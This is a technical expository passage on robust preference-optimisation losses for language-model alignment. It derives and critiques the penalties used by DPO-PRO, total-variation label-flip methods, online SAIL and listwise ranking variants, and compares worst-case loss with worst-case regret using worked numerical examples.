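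If the gradient changes at a bounded rate, the error in this approximation is of order $\rho^2$. In the logistic example with a score of 2 and $\|b\|_*=1$, letting the example move by at most 0.5 lowers its score to 1.5 and raises the loss by 0.0745, while the gradient penalty is 0.0596. If the example can move by at most 0.05, the loss rises by 0.00609 and the gradient penalty is 0.00596, so cutting the radius tenfold reduces the error about a hundredfold. At a radius of 0.5, the exact penalty from the ordinary Wasserstein distance was 0.5, nearly seven times the true penalty under the cap, so two balls with the same radius and centre can penalise a model very differently.

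Adversarial training applies this idea to neural networks, and Selvi and colleagues note that it is equivalent to DRO over a type-$\infty$ Wasserstein ball. Shaham and colleagues describe it as alternating between shifting each training example within its permitted region to raise the loss and updating the network on the shifted examples. Finding the worst shift exactly is intractable for a general network, so they replace the loss with its linear approximation around each example and take a single step. Training this way takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. The network therefore trains on an approximate worst case, and the gradient penalty in turn approximates the exact penalty.

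Training a model to be robust to shifted inputs also doesn't necessarily prevent overfitting, which is the usual reason for adding a penalty. Selvi and colleagues review evidence that adversarially trained models overfit badly, sometimes more than ordinarily trained ones. A type-$\infty$ ball on the features never changes a label, and it usually needs a very large radius to give a meaningful guarantee against sampling error. Selvi and colleagues therefore add a second layer of robustness, over an ordinary Wasserstein ball in which labels can flip.

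## Deriving the penalty for an uncertain preference label

A preference label has only two possible values, so uncertainty about it is far easier to handle than uncertainty about a matrix of features. For each pair, the only uncertain quantity is the probability that people prefer the first response, and the worst-case loss over that probability has a short exact formula. Kim and colleagues derive one version of the formula in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* and call their method DPO-PRO, for DPO with preference robustness.

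### The worst case for a single pair

DPO-PRO leaves the prompts and responses alone and lets only the preference probability vary. Kim and colleagues reason that developers control how prompts and responses arise, whereas judgements stay noisy whether people or models make them. For each pair, the data supply a preference strength $q$, and the uncertainty set contains every probability $p$ that is close enough to $q$ in chi-squared divergence. With two verdicts, this divergence is

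$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,q)=\frac{(p-q)^2}{q}+\frac{\big((1-p)-(1-q)\big)^2}{1-q}=\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

Requiring it to be at most $\rho$ gives

$$(p-q)^2\le\rho\,q(1-q),$$

so $p$ can differ from $q$ by at most $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$. For the pair with six votes out of ten, a radius of 0.1 allows a difference of 0.155, and $p$ can lie anywhere from 0.445 to 0.755.

Now hold the model fixed, so that the margin $m$ and the two label losses are just numbers. If the true probability were $p$, the expected loss would be

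$$p\,\ell_1+(1-p)\,\ell_{-1}=\ell_{-1}-p\,m,$$

because the two losses differ by exactly $m$. As a function of $p$ this is a straight line with slope $-m$, and a straight line reaches its highest point at one end of the range. With a positive margin, the loss is highest at the smallest allowed $p$. With a negative margin, it is highest at the largest. Since a probability must also stay between 0 and 1, the worst-case probability is

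$$\hat p=\begin{cases}\max\{0,\;q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\} & \text{if } m>0,\\[2pt] \min\{1,\;q+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\} & \text{if } m<0.\end{cases}$$

The nominal loss is the same line evaluated at $q$. Subtracting it leaves $(q-\hat p)\,m$, so the penalty is

$$R=\begin{cases}\min\{q,\;\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\}\;|m| & \text{if } m>0,\\[2pt] \min\{1-q,\;\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\}\;|m| & \text{if } m<0.\end{cases}$$

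Suppose the model has a margin of 2 on the six-out-of-ten pair. The nominal loss is 0.927 and the penalty is $0.155\times2=0.310$, for a total of 1.237. Computing the expected loss directly at $p=0.445$ gives the same total.

The clipping at 0 and 1 rarely matters. For a positive margin, it takes effect only when $q$ is below $\rho/(1+\rho)$, which is 0.091 at a radius of 0.1. At this radius, the model would have to favour a response that more than nine in ten people reject. If the model agrees with the majority, clipping never takes effect at any radius up to 1. Kim and colleagues plot the coefficient of $|m|$ for several radii and observe that its peak moves away from $q=0.5$ when the radius is large. The formula implies that this shift begins when $\rho$ passes 1. At a radius of 3, for instance, the coefficient for a model that favours the second response peaks at 0.75, when $q=0.25$.

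Without clipping, the penalty has a statistical meaning. The label is random, so the loss equals $\ell_1$ with probability $q$ and $\ell_{-1}$ otherwise. Two values that lie $|m|$ apart and occur with these probabilities have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)}\,|m|$, and therefore

$$R=\sqrt{\rho}\times(\text{standard deviation of the loss over the random label}).$$

This is the chi-squared identity $\sqrt{\rho V}$ again, with two verdicts in place of $n$ training examples.

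### The penalty over a whole dataset

Let $c_i$ be the clipped coefficient for pair $i$. Averaging over $N$ pairs gives the objective that DPO-PRO minimises:

$$W_\rho(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\,q_i\,\ell_1^{(i)}+(1-q_i)\,\ell_{-1}^{(i)}+c_i\,|m_i|\,\Big].$$

The equation is an identity and, like the chi-squared result for reweighted examples, it holds for any form of model.

Kim and colleagues describe the result as the original DPO loss plus a regularisation term. However, the first part is the soft-label loss at $q$, and most DPO runs use hard labels. A developer who moves from ordinary DPO to DPO-PRO therefore adds both soft labels and the regularisation term. The soft labels alone give each pair a finite best margin.

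The worst case is also taken separately for each pair, so all the labels can be wrong by their full allowance at once, each in the direction that most raises the current model's loss. That might be roughly right for a bias that affects the whole dataset, such as a preference for long answers that the model has also learned. But independent sampling errors would mostly cancel over thousands of pairs, so for them $W_\rho$ greatly overstates the likely error in the average loss.

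The workshop abstract for the method, *DPO-PRO*, describes the penalty as falling on overconfidence under weak preference signals. The formula fits that description only loosely. The coefficient shrinks as the signal gets stronger, but slowly. At a radius of 0.1, it is 0.158 for $q=0.5$, 0.095 for $q=0.9$ and 0.031 for $q=0.99$. The penalty is also proportional to the whole margin, not just the part that exceeds the evidence. On the six-out-of-ten pair, a margin of 0.405 adds 0.063 to the loss even though it matches the vote exactly.

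### Any ball around a binary label is an interval

Chi-squared divergence is convenient here but not essential. A distribution over two verdicts is a single number between 0 and 1, and a convex set of numbers is an interval. Whatever divergence the developer picks, the uncertainty set therefore runs from some lower end $a$ to some upper end $b$, with $q$ in between. The expected loss is still a straight line in $p$, so

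$$R=\begin{cases}(q-a)\,|m| & \text{if } m>0,\\ (b-q)\,|m| & \text{if } m<0.\end{cases}$$

The divergence affects the worst case only through the endpoints $a$ and $b$, so the set need not be convex. For example, a set containing just 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 gives the same worst case as the interval from 0.4 to 0.8.

Conversely, adding a penalty of $0.1\,|m|$ to the loss on a pair with $q=0.6$ gives the worst-case loss over label probabilities from 0.5 to 0.7. The coefficient cannot exceed $q$ for positive margins or $1-q$ for negative ones, because the interval would then include probabilities below 0 or above 1. A penalty on $m^2$ does not correspond to any fixed set of label probabilities, since the worst-case loss on a label can grow only in proportion to the margin.

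Kim and colleagues suggest KL divergence as an alternative. The ends of the interval then solve

$$p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}=\rho,$$

which has no closed-form solution, though a one-dimensional search finds the answer quickly. Code that does this needs the same clipping as before. At $q=0.96$ and $\rho=0.05$, the equation has no solution above $q$, because the left side reaches only 0.041 at $p=1$, and the upper end is simply 1.

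With two possible verdicts, total variation distance equals $|p-q|$, so the interval extends by $\rho$ on each side, stopping at 0 or 1 if it reaches them first.

The same radius gives intervals of different widths under different divergences. For small changes, KL divergence is about half of chi-squared, so the table pairs a KL radius of 0.05 with a chi-squared radius of 0.1. The total variation radius of 0.155 gives the same interval as the chi-squared radius at $q=0.6$.

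| Uncertainty set | $q=0.6$ | $q=0.8$ | $q=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, radius 0.1 | 0.445 to 0.755 | 0.674 to 0.926 | 1 only |
| $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, radius 0.05 | 0.443 to 0.750 | 0.665 to 0.915 | 1 only |
| Total variation, radius 0.155 | 0.445 to 0.755 | 0.645 to 0.955 | 0.845 to 1 |

At $q=0.6$ the three choices are nearly interchangeable. At $q=0.8$ the KL interval extends further towards 0.5 than towards 1, so a model that agrees with the majority has a slightly larger coefficient under KL (0.135) than under chi-squared (0.126).

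The divergences behave differently when the label is hard. With $q=1$, the chi-squared condition becomes $(p-1)^2\le0$, which only $p=1$ satisfies. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is infinite for every $p$ below 1, because $p$ then gives some probability to a verdict with zero probability under $q$. Both sets therefore contain only $p=1$, and the penalty disappears. Reversing the arguments changes this, since $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ at $q=1$ is $-\log p$, and a radius of 0.05 would still allow probabilities down to 0.951. Total variation also allows probabilities below 1.

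DPO-PRO adds no penalty to hard-labelled pairs, which are exactly the pairs where the ordinary loss has no finite best margin and include every pair with a single vote. This is awkward for a method aimed at overconfidence, though Kim and colleagues present it as a convenience because one loss then handles both soft and hard labels and treats the hard ones as ground truth. Their remedy is to replace 1 with $1-\varepsilon$ and 0 with $\varepsilon$ before applying the formula. All hard-labelled pairs then have the same label uncertainty, so the coefficient is the same whether the preference is weak or strong.

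### Labels that may have flipped

For preference data, the radius of a total variation ball can be read as the largest share of verdicts that could be reversed. Total variation is also the Wasserstein distance between two label distributions when the distance between the two labels is 1. Two groups of researchers use this ball, one centring it on a soft label and the other on a hard label, and they get different penalties.

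Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, start from preference probabilities that lie strictly between 0 and 1. They assume that every probability is at least $\delta$ away from both limits and keep the radius below $\delta$, so the interval from $q-\rho$ to $q+\rho$ never needs clipping. The penalty on a pair is then

$$R=\rho\,|m|,$$

whatever the value of $q$. A pair on which people split evenly and one on which 85% agree have the same coefficient. Li and colleagues state the theorem for log-linear models, in which the logarithm of a response's probability is a linear function of the parameters apart from a normalising term. A remark in the paper correctly adds that the identity itself doesn't need this assumption.

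Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, start from hard labels. Their method also guards against changes in the prompts and in the mix of user groups, but the part concerned with labels stands on its own. List the winner first, so that $q=1$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the label should have been the other way round. The uncertainty set allows any $\varepsilon$ from 0 to $\rho$. The expected loss is

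$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_1+\varepsilon\,\ell_{-1}=\ell_1+\varepsilon\,m.$$

If $m$ is positive, the largest value occurs at $\varepsilon=\rho$. If $m$ is negative, a flip would lower the loss, and the largest value occurs at $\varepsilon=0$. The robust loss is therefore

$$\ell_1+\rho\,\max(0,m).$$

The interval has endpoints $a=1-\rho$ and $b=1$, so the label probability can only move down from 1. With a radius of 0.1 and a margin of 2, the loss rises from 0.127 to 0.327. At a margin of $-2$ it stays at 2.127, because the model already ranks the pair against the label and lowering the label probability cannot increase the loss. The added term gives a hard-labelled pair a finite best margin, which chi-squared cannot do.

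When a dataset has several votes per pair, a robust loss depends on whether the votes are stored separately or combined into one soft label. In ordinary DPO, both formats produce the same average loss. For the six-out-of-ten pair with a positive margin $m$ and a radius of 0.1, total variation around the soft label gives a penalty of $0.1\,m$. If the ten votes are kept as separate examples, only the six votes for the first response can raise the loss by flipping, so the average penalty falls to $0.06\,m$. Under chi-squared, the penalty is $0.155\,m$ for the soft label and zero for the separate votes. A developer therefore has to decide how to store the votes before choosing a radius.

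### The gradient and the kink at zero

We train with the gradient of the worst-case loss, but the worst-case probability also depends on the model. Danskin's theorem, a standard result about functions defined by a maximum, lets us ignore this dependence if the inner problem has exactly one solution. The gradient of the worst-case loss then equals the gradient of the expected loss with that solution held constant.

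For a single pair we can see this without the theorem. As long as $m$ is not zero, a small change in the margin leaves $\hat p$ exactly where it is, at one end of the interval. The derivative of the robust loss with respect to the margin is then

$$\sigma(m)-\hat p,$$

compared with $\sigma(m)-q$ for the nominal loss. Each training step is an ordinary soft-label step with $\hat p$ in place of $q$. The extra computation per pair amounts to checking the sign of the margin and taking one square root. Since each pair has its own worst case, the gradient on a random batch is also an unbiased estimate of the gradient on the whole dataset.

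To apply the theorem, Kim and colleagues need the inner solution to be unique. They argue that uniqueness follows from the objective being linear in $p$, but linearity isn't sufficient. A linear function has a single maximum on an interval only if its slope is nonzero, and the slope here is $-m$. When the margin is zero, both verdicts have a loss of 0.693, so every $p$ in the interval gives the same expected loss and is a solution.

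This case is common because training usually begins at the reference model, where every margin is zero. The robust loss has a kink at zero, so it has no gradient there. For the six-out-of-ten pair at a radius of 0.1, the slope is $0.5-0.445=0.055$ just above zero and $0.5-0.755=-0.255$ just below. Any number between these two slopes is a *subgradient*, the slope of a line that touches the loss curve at zero and never rises above the curve.

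When the two losses are equal, the published formula uses the upper end of the interval. On the first step, this gives the six-out-of-ten pair a derivative of $-0.255$, which raises the margin more than twice as strongly as the nominal value of $-0.1$ would. If the same two responses appear in the opposite order, $q$ is 0.4, the upper end is 0.555 and the derivative is $-0.055$. The first step then favours the response that four out of ten people preferred, so the direction of the first update depends on the order in which the dataset lists the responses.

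Setting $\hat p=q$ whenever the margin is exactly zero removes this dependence, and this choice is valid because $q$ always lies in the interval. The first step is then the same as in soft-label DPO. Coding the penalty as $c\,|m|$ does this automatically in software such as PyTorch, which sets the derivative of $|m|$ to zero at zero.

The flaw probably did little harm in practice. Because the pairs share parameters, the first update moves nearly all the margins, so exact ties are confined to the first batch. Kim and colleagues also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps. The kink has a more lasting effect. The slopes on either side of it differ by the width of the interval, and because they have opposite signs here, the loss is smallest at a margin of exactly zero.

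### Responses that the current model generates

So far the pairs have been fixed in advance. In online training, the current model writes two responses to each prompt, and an annotator or reward model compares them. Li and colleagues work in this setting, building on a method named SAIL (Ding and co-authors, 2024), which applies a DPO-style loss to the model's own responses. For a fixed model the responses have a fixed distribution, so the derivation for a single pair carries over and the worst-case loss is

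$$L_{\text{SAIL}}(\theta)+\rho\,\mathbb E\,|m|,$$

with the average taken over pairs of responses from the current model. (They write the margin as $\beta h$, so their constant is $\rho\beta$.)

The identity still holds exactly, but updating the model now changes which responses it produces as well as their margins, so the gradient needs an additional term. The model can thus lower the penalty either by reducing its margins or by no longer producing the responses that have large ones.

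Two responses are enough to show the second route. Let the reference model produce each of them half the time, and let the trained model produce the first with probability $s$. Two independent samples differ with probability $2s(1-s)$, and identical samples have a margin of zero, so the average size of the margin is

$$2s(1-s)\,\beta\left|\log\frac{s}{1-s}\right|.$$

Divided by $\beta$, the online penalty is 0 at $s=0.5$, rises to 0.45 near $s=0.82$, and falls to 0.09 at $s=0.99$. A model that always gives the same response has no penalty. On a fixed dataset, the penalty would keep growing with the log-odds. The online penalty therefore does less to stop a model from collapsing onto one answer, even though the formula looks the same.

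Because the online penalty rises and falls, it is also not convex, so gradient descent may stop at a suboptimal point. Li and colleagues prove that the penalty is *weakly convex* for log-linear models with a finite set of responses and bounded parameters, meaning that adding a large enough multiple of $\|\theta\|^2$ makes it convex. They use this to show that their algorithm gets close to a nearly stationary point, where no small change in the parameters would improve the objective much. The number of comparisons needed grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance on the squared gradient of a smoothed version of the objective. The proof doesn't cover neural networks.

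They also tested the formula on a small synthetic problem with 12 candidate responses per prompt and a seven-parameter model. With $\beta=0.1$ and a radius of 0.075, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.6923 under the true preferences and 0.6960 under the worst ones. The average of $|h|$ was 0.4928, so the formula predicts a penalty of 0.0037, which matches the difference between the two losses. Robust training cut that average to 0.0025 and the worst-case loss to 0.6932, but the loss under the true preferences rose to 0.6931, which is $\log2$, the loss of a model that has not moved from the reference. The test therefore confirms the algebra but doesn't show that the robust model learned any preferences.

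### From pairs to rankings

Some datasets contain a ranking of several responses to each prompt, and Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, extend the exact penalty to them. They use the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best response out of all $K$, then the best of those remaining, and so on. Give response $i$ the score $g_i=\beta\log\big(\pi(y_i\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)\big)$, so that the margin of a pair is the difference between two scores. At each stage, the chance of choosing a response is proportional to $e^{g_i}$. If $\tau$ is a ranking and $\tau_i$ the response in position $i$, the loss is

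$$\ell(\tau)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\log\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{g_{\tau_j}}-g_{\tau_i}\right].$$

With two responses this is the DPO loss.

The uncertainty set is a total variation ball around the recorded ranking $\tau^*$, which means that up to $\rho$ of the probability may move to other rankings. With three or more responses the set is no longer an interval, because there are $K!$ possible rankings, each with its own probability. The expected loss is still linear in those probabilities, however, so the worst case moves the whole allowance to the ranking with the highest loss:

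$$\ell_{\text{rob}}=\ell(\tau^*)+\rho\Big[\max_\tau\ell(\tau)-\ell(\tau^*)\Big].$$

Ten responses have more than 3.6 million possible rankings, but finding the worst one doesn't require a search, because Wu and colleagues prove that it lists the responses from the lowest score to the highest. The scores that the loss subtracts have the same total in every ranking, so only the logarithms matter. Suppose that a response comes directly before one with a lower score. Swapping the two changes only the logarithm computed after the first of them has left the list. That logarithm now includes the higher score instead of the lower one, so the loss rises. Repeating such swaps leads to ascending order.

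For three responses with scores 2, 1 and 0, the ranking that agrees with the model has a loss of 0.72 and the reverse ranking has a loss of 3.72. If the recorded ranking agrees with the model, a radius of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.30. This ranking penalty is not the sum of pairwise penalties. The ranking's three pairs have margins of 1, 1 and 2, so applying TPO's label penalty to each pair would give a total of 0.40.

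Ties arise here too, and there are more of them. At the reference model, all the scores are zero, so all $K!$ rankings have the same loss. Wu and colleagues allow for multiple solutions and show that the subgradients of the maximum are the weighted averages of the gradients of the tied rankings, so any fixed rule for breaking ties gives a valid subgradient. Applied to two responses, the same reasoning fills the gap in the argument for DPO-PRO by showing that the published formula gives a subgradient at zero, where no gradient exists. This result does not require a log-linear model, because the robust loss on a pair is the larger of two smooth functions, one for each end of the interval.

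Wu and colleagues describe the work of Li and colleagues as an exact pairwise penalty and present their own as a listwise penalty that includes pairs. At the same radius, the two penalties differ for pairs. With two responses, the ranking formula reduces to $\rho\max(0,m)$, the penalty that Jian and Yang derive for a hard label. For a positive margin, averaging this penalty over labels that favour the first response with probability $q$ gives $\rho q\,m$. The penalty around the soft label is $\rho\,m$, which is twice as large when the labels are evenly divided.

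## What the penalty does to confident predictions

The worst-case loss for a single pair has one minimum, and its location shows how much confidence the penalty allows. Suppose the model can set the pair's margin $m$ freely, and the uncertainty set runs from $a$ to $b$, with the estimated preference strength $q$ in between. The slope of the worst-case loss is $\sigma(m)-a$ at positive margins and $\sigma(m)-b$ at negative ones.

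If $a$ is above 0.5, the loss keeps falling as the margin rises through zero, and it stops falling where $\sigma(m)=a$. If $b$ is below 0.5, the lowest point is on the negative side, where $\sigma(m)=b$. If the interval contains 0.5, the loss falls until the margin reaches zero and rises afterwards. One rule covers all three cases. The robust target probability $p^*$ is the point of the interval nearest to 0.5, and the best margin is its log-odds:

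$$m^*_{\text{rob}}=\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}.$$

If eight out of ten annotators prefer the first response in a pair, a chi-squared radius of 0.1 gives an interval from 0.674 to 0.926. The target is therefore 0.674, and the best margin is 0.72, compared with 1.39 under the ordinary soft-label loss. If six out of ten prefer it, the interval contains 0.5 and the best margin is zero.

### The maximum-entropy reading

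The entropy of a label, $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$, is the expected loss of someone who knows the preference probability $p$ and predicts it. It peaks at 0.693 when $p=0.5$ and falls symmetrically to zero at $p=0$ and $p=1$. Among any set of probabilities, the one nearest to 0.5 therefore has the highest entropy.

This is the simplest case of a general theorem. In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) show that for any closed, convex set of distributions over finitely many outcomes, exactly one prediction minimises the worst-case log loss, and it is the distribution in the set with the highest entropy. They trace the idea back at least to work by Flemming Topsøe in 1979.

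For a binary label the proof is short. Whatever probability the model predicts, its worst-case loss is at least its expected loss when the true probability is $p^*$, which is at least $H(p^*)$ because no prediction has a lower expected loss than the true probability. Predicting $p^*$ achieves this bound. If $p^*$ is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.693 whatever the true probability. If $p^*$ equals $a$ and is above 0.5, the expected loss falls as the true probability rises, so the worst case is a true probability of $a$. In the eight-out-of-ten example, predicting 0.8 has a worst-case loss of 0.676, and predicting 0.674 lowers it to 0.632.

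The theorem doesn't give an independent reason to adopt either principle. Grünwald and Dawid say they neither advocate nor criticise maximum entropy, and they warn that minimax methods have problems of their own.

### The zero-target range

The best margin is zero whenever the interval reaches 0.5. For the chi-squared ball this means $(q-0.5)^2\le\rho\,q(1-q)$. Writing $d=q-0.5$, so that $q(1-q)=\tfrac14-d^2$, gives $d^2(1+\rho)\le\rho/4$, and hence

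$$|q-0.5|\le\frac12\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}}.$$

Kim and colleagues tried three radii on general alignment data. The zero-target range is 0.349 to 0.651 at a radius of 0.1, 0.415 to 0.585 at 0.03, and 0.455 to 0.545 at 0.008. With ten votes per pair, the best margin for a six-to-four split is therefore zero at the largest radius, the same as for an even split. It is 0.06 at a radius of 0.03 and 0.23 at 0.008, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary loss.

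Other uncertainty sets have their own ranges. Under total variation the condition is simply $|q-0.5|\le\rho$. Under KL divergence the ends of the interval have no closed form, but the range does:

$$|q-0.5|\le\tfrac12\sqrt{1-e^{-2\rho}}.$$

At a KL radius of 0.05 this gives 0.346 to 0.654, almost the same as chi-squared at 0.1.

A pair inside the range still affects training. Other pairs push on its margin through the shared parameters, and the kink at zero opposes small pushes. At a radius of 0.1, the margin of the six-out-of-ten pair stays at zero unless the other pairs push it up with a force above 0.055 or down with a force above 0.255. These thresholds are the sizes of the slopes on either side of the kink. Lasso coefficients stay at zero for the same reason. If a developer deleted the pair instead, even a small push from the other pairs would move its margin.

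### Margins for stronger signals

The table assumes a chi-squared radius of 0.1 and a model that can fit the pair exactly. The coefficient multiplies $|m|$ in the penalty when the model agrees with the majority. The last column is the increase in expected loss, relative to predicting $q$, if $q$ is the true preference.

| Preference strength $q$ | Penalty coefficient | Ordinary best margin | Robust best margin | Extra loss if $q$ is correct |
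|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.155 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 | 0.126 | 1.39 | 0.72 | 0.040 |
| 0.95 | 0.069 | 2.94 | 2.00 | 0.028 |
| 0.99 | 0.031 | 4.60 | 3.14 | 0.018 |

As the signal strengthens, the coefficient falls, but the reduction in the best margin grows from about 0.4 to about 1.5 because the log-odds curve is steepest near 0 and 1. For example, lowering a probability from 0.99 to 0.959 reduces the log-odds more than lowering it from 0.8 to 0.674. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the reduction in the margin divides the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by 58 at $q=0.6$ and by about two million at $q=0.99$.

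For very strong signals the pattern is simple. Let $\varepsilon=1-q$ be the share of people who disagree. Once $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $\rho$, the lower end of the interval lies about $\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}$ below 1, so

$$m^*_{\text{rob}}\approx\tfrac12\log\frac1\varepsilon+\tfrac12\log\frac1\rho.$$

Each tenfold fall in disagreement adds 2.3 to the ordinary best margin but only about 1.15 to the robust one. At $q=0.9999$ the two margins are 9.21 and 5.72. Kim and colleagues say that the penalty diminishes for strong signals and lets the model express stronger preferences. The penalty's coefficient does shrink, and the robust margin does keep rising, but the penalty reduces the margin most where the evidence is strongest.

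Total variation limits confident predictions more strictly. The target never exceeds $1-\rho$, so the margin never exceeds $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, which is 2.20 at a radius of 0.1. Jian and Yang prove that this limit is the best margin for a hard label, and that the best margin becomes zero once the radius reaches one half. They say the penalty reduces overconfidence in weak preferences, but at a radius of 0.1 a single vote leads to a margin of 2.20 whether the question is divisive or obvious.

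If the dataset stores repeated votes separately, averaging their penalties gives an intermediate result. For six votes out of ten and a radius of 0.1, the slope at positive margins is $\sigma(m)-0.6+0.06$, so the target is 0.54 and the best margin is 0.16. With total variation around the combined soft label, the best margin is zero.

The penalty also slows training towards these targets. Just above a margin of zero, the ordinary loss for the eight-out-of-ten pair has a slope of $-0.30$ and the robust loss a slope of $-0.17$. A run that stops before either loss reaches its minimum will therefore tend to have smaller margins under the robust loss.

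### Calibration and error in the estimate

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, people should prefer the first response in 80% of the pairs where the model gives that response a probability of 80%. Kim and colleagues write that their robust loss encourages "calibrated learning", because the model may be confident only when the preference signal is strong. But soft-label DPO already has this property, since the margin that minimises its loss gives a preference probability of exactly $q$.

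If $q$ is correct, the robust loss makes the model underconfident at every preference strength except 0, 0.5 and 1. The resulting increase in expected loss is greatest at the edges of the zero-target range. At a radius of 0.1, the increase is 0.046 for a pair with $q=0.651$, because the model predicts an even split.

The case for the penalty must therefore rest on errors in $q$. The penalty can help only when $q$ overstates the preference, and it increases the expected loss when $q$ understates it. For the six-out-of-ten pair, predicting 0.5 has a lower expected loss than predicting 0.6 only if the true preference is below 0.55. If the true preference is 0.5, the ordinary target of 0.6 has an expected loss 0.020 above that of a perfect prediction, while the robust target of 0.5 has no excess loss. If the true preference is 0.7, the excess is 0.022 for the ordinary target and 0.082 for the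 robust target.

Uncertainty about $q$ alone does not justify this trade. Suppose the true preference is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7. The average loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.6, the mean of the two, but minimising the worst-case loss gives 0.5. In general, the prediction that minimises average loss for pairs with the same estimate is the mean of their true preferences. Lower confidence therefore reduces average loss only if estimates tend to be too extreme.

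Small samples do produce such estimates, but the correction needed may be modest. If every preference strength from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the vote, six votes out of ten imply an average true preference of $7/12$, or 0.583. That lowers the margin from 0.41 to 0.34, whereas the robust loss at a radius of 0.1 lowers it to zero.

The robust loss reduces confidence compared with hard-label DPO, but soft labels alone would give a finite best margin. Even with accurate soft labels, a flexible model might still become overconfident on new pairs because it fits accidental features of the training pairs. Lower training targets could offset this, but the calculation for a single pair can't show whether they do.

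### Worst-case loss and worst-case regret

Part of the underconfidence comes from measuring damage by loss. A perfect prediction has an expected loss of 0.693 when people are evenly split and 0.562 when 75% of them prefer one option. Worst-case loss gives weight to the even split partly because labels are hardest to predict there, and no model can reduce that part of the loss.

An example in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows how this can distort a choice. A model must predict a number, under squared error, and can answer only 0.3 or 0.6. Under one possible distribution the number is always 0.1. Under the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. The answer 0.3 is within 0.2 of both means, but minimising the worst-case loss selects 0.6, because the randomness in the second distribution adds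 0.25 to the loss of either answer. *Regret* subtracts the lowest loss available under each distribution. The worst-case regret is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6, so minimising it selects 0.3.

Applied to a preference label, the regret of a prediction is its expected loss minus the entropy $H(p)$. This is largest at one end of the interval, and the best margin makes the two ends equally bad:

$$m^*_{\text{reg}}=\frac{H(a)-H(b)}{b-a}.$$

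At a radius of 0.1, this gives a margin of 0.42 for the six-out-of-ten pair and 1.46, 3.07 and 4.16 for the other three strengths in the table. All four are much closer to the ordinary margins than to the robust ones, and the first three are slightly larger than the ordinary margins. The same uncertainty set can therefore leave the model's confidence nearly unchanged.

Computing the regret version takes little extra work. Its loss is made of the same two curves as the robust loss, shifted by constants, which moves the kink from zero to $m^*_{\text{reg}}$. Grünwald and Dawid consider regret the more natural criterion in many statistical problems and prove that their minimax theorems extend to it.

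Minimising worst-case regret can also lead to a poor choice. In a second example by Agarwal and Zhang, two models have losses of 0.5 and slightly more than 0.5 under one distribution, and 0.9 and 0.4 under another. Minimising worst-case regret selects the first model for its tiny advantage, while minimising worst-case loss selects the second, which they call arguably the right choice.

The gap between the two criteria also depends on the size of the uncertainty. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) studies least squares when an adversary can shift the data. As the shift shrinks towards zero, minimising worst-case loss achieves the best possible rate of regret. When the size of the shift is fixed, on some problems it is worse than the best method by a factor that depends on the dimension. The uncertainty in this study concerns whole data points, so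 these rates do not transfer directly to preference labels.

### What a margin of zero preserves

The margin measures change from the reference model, so a margin of zero means the ratio of the two responses' probabilities hasn't changed. If the reference model makes the first response nine times as probable as the second, the trained model does too, even if annotators were evenly split. The penalty limits only the confidence that training adds to what the reference model already had.

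Reference models often favour the response that annotators rejected. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that even a reference model already trained on preferences gave the rejected response the higher probability on about 45% of pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. They call the consequence *premature satisfaction*. DPO's gradient shrinks once the margin is positive, although the model may still favour the rejected response. In their example, $\beta$ is 1 and the log-probability ratio of the preferred response to the rejected one rises from $-3$ to $-1$. The margin is then 2 and the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen to 0.119, but the rejected response is still 2.7 times as probable as the preferred one.

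Lowering the best margin makes such reversals harder to correct. Suppose that 80% of people prefer the first response but the reference model makes the second 100 times as probable. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the value Kim and colleagues used, the ordinary best margin multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by $4^4=256$, which makes the first response 2.6 times as probable. The robust best margin at a radius of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by only 18, so the second response remains 5.5 times as probable even though most people prefer the first.

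Yuan and colleagues address the problem by replacing the reference ratio with 1 whenever the reference model favours the rejected response. For those pairs, a margin of zero then means that the two responses have equal probabilities.

If training lowers the probabilities of the two responses from 0.04 and 0.02 to 0.004 and 0.002, the margin is still zero, but 0.054 of probability has moved to responses that nobody compared. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem *likelihood underdetermination* and note that methods which contrast preferred and rejected responses often lower the probability of both. A penalty on $|m|$ cannot prevent this drop because it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

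### When pairs share parameters

A language model cannot set each margin separately, so training produces a compromise between pairs. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO chooses, from the rewards the model can represent, those whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it was compared. If the model cannot represent the true rewards, the result depends on which pairs the dataset contains most often.

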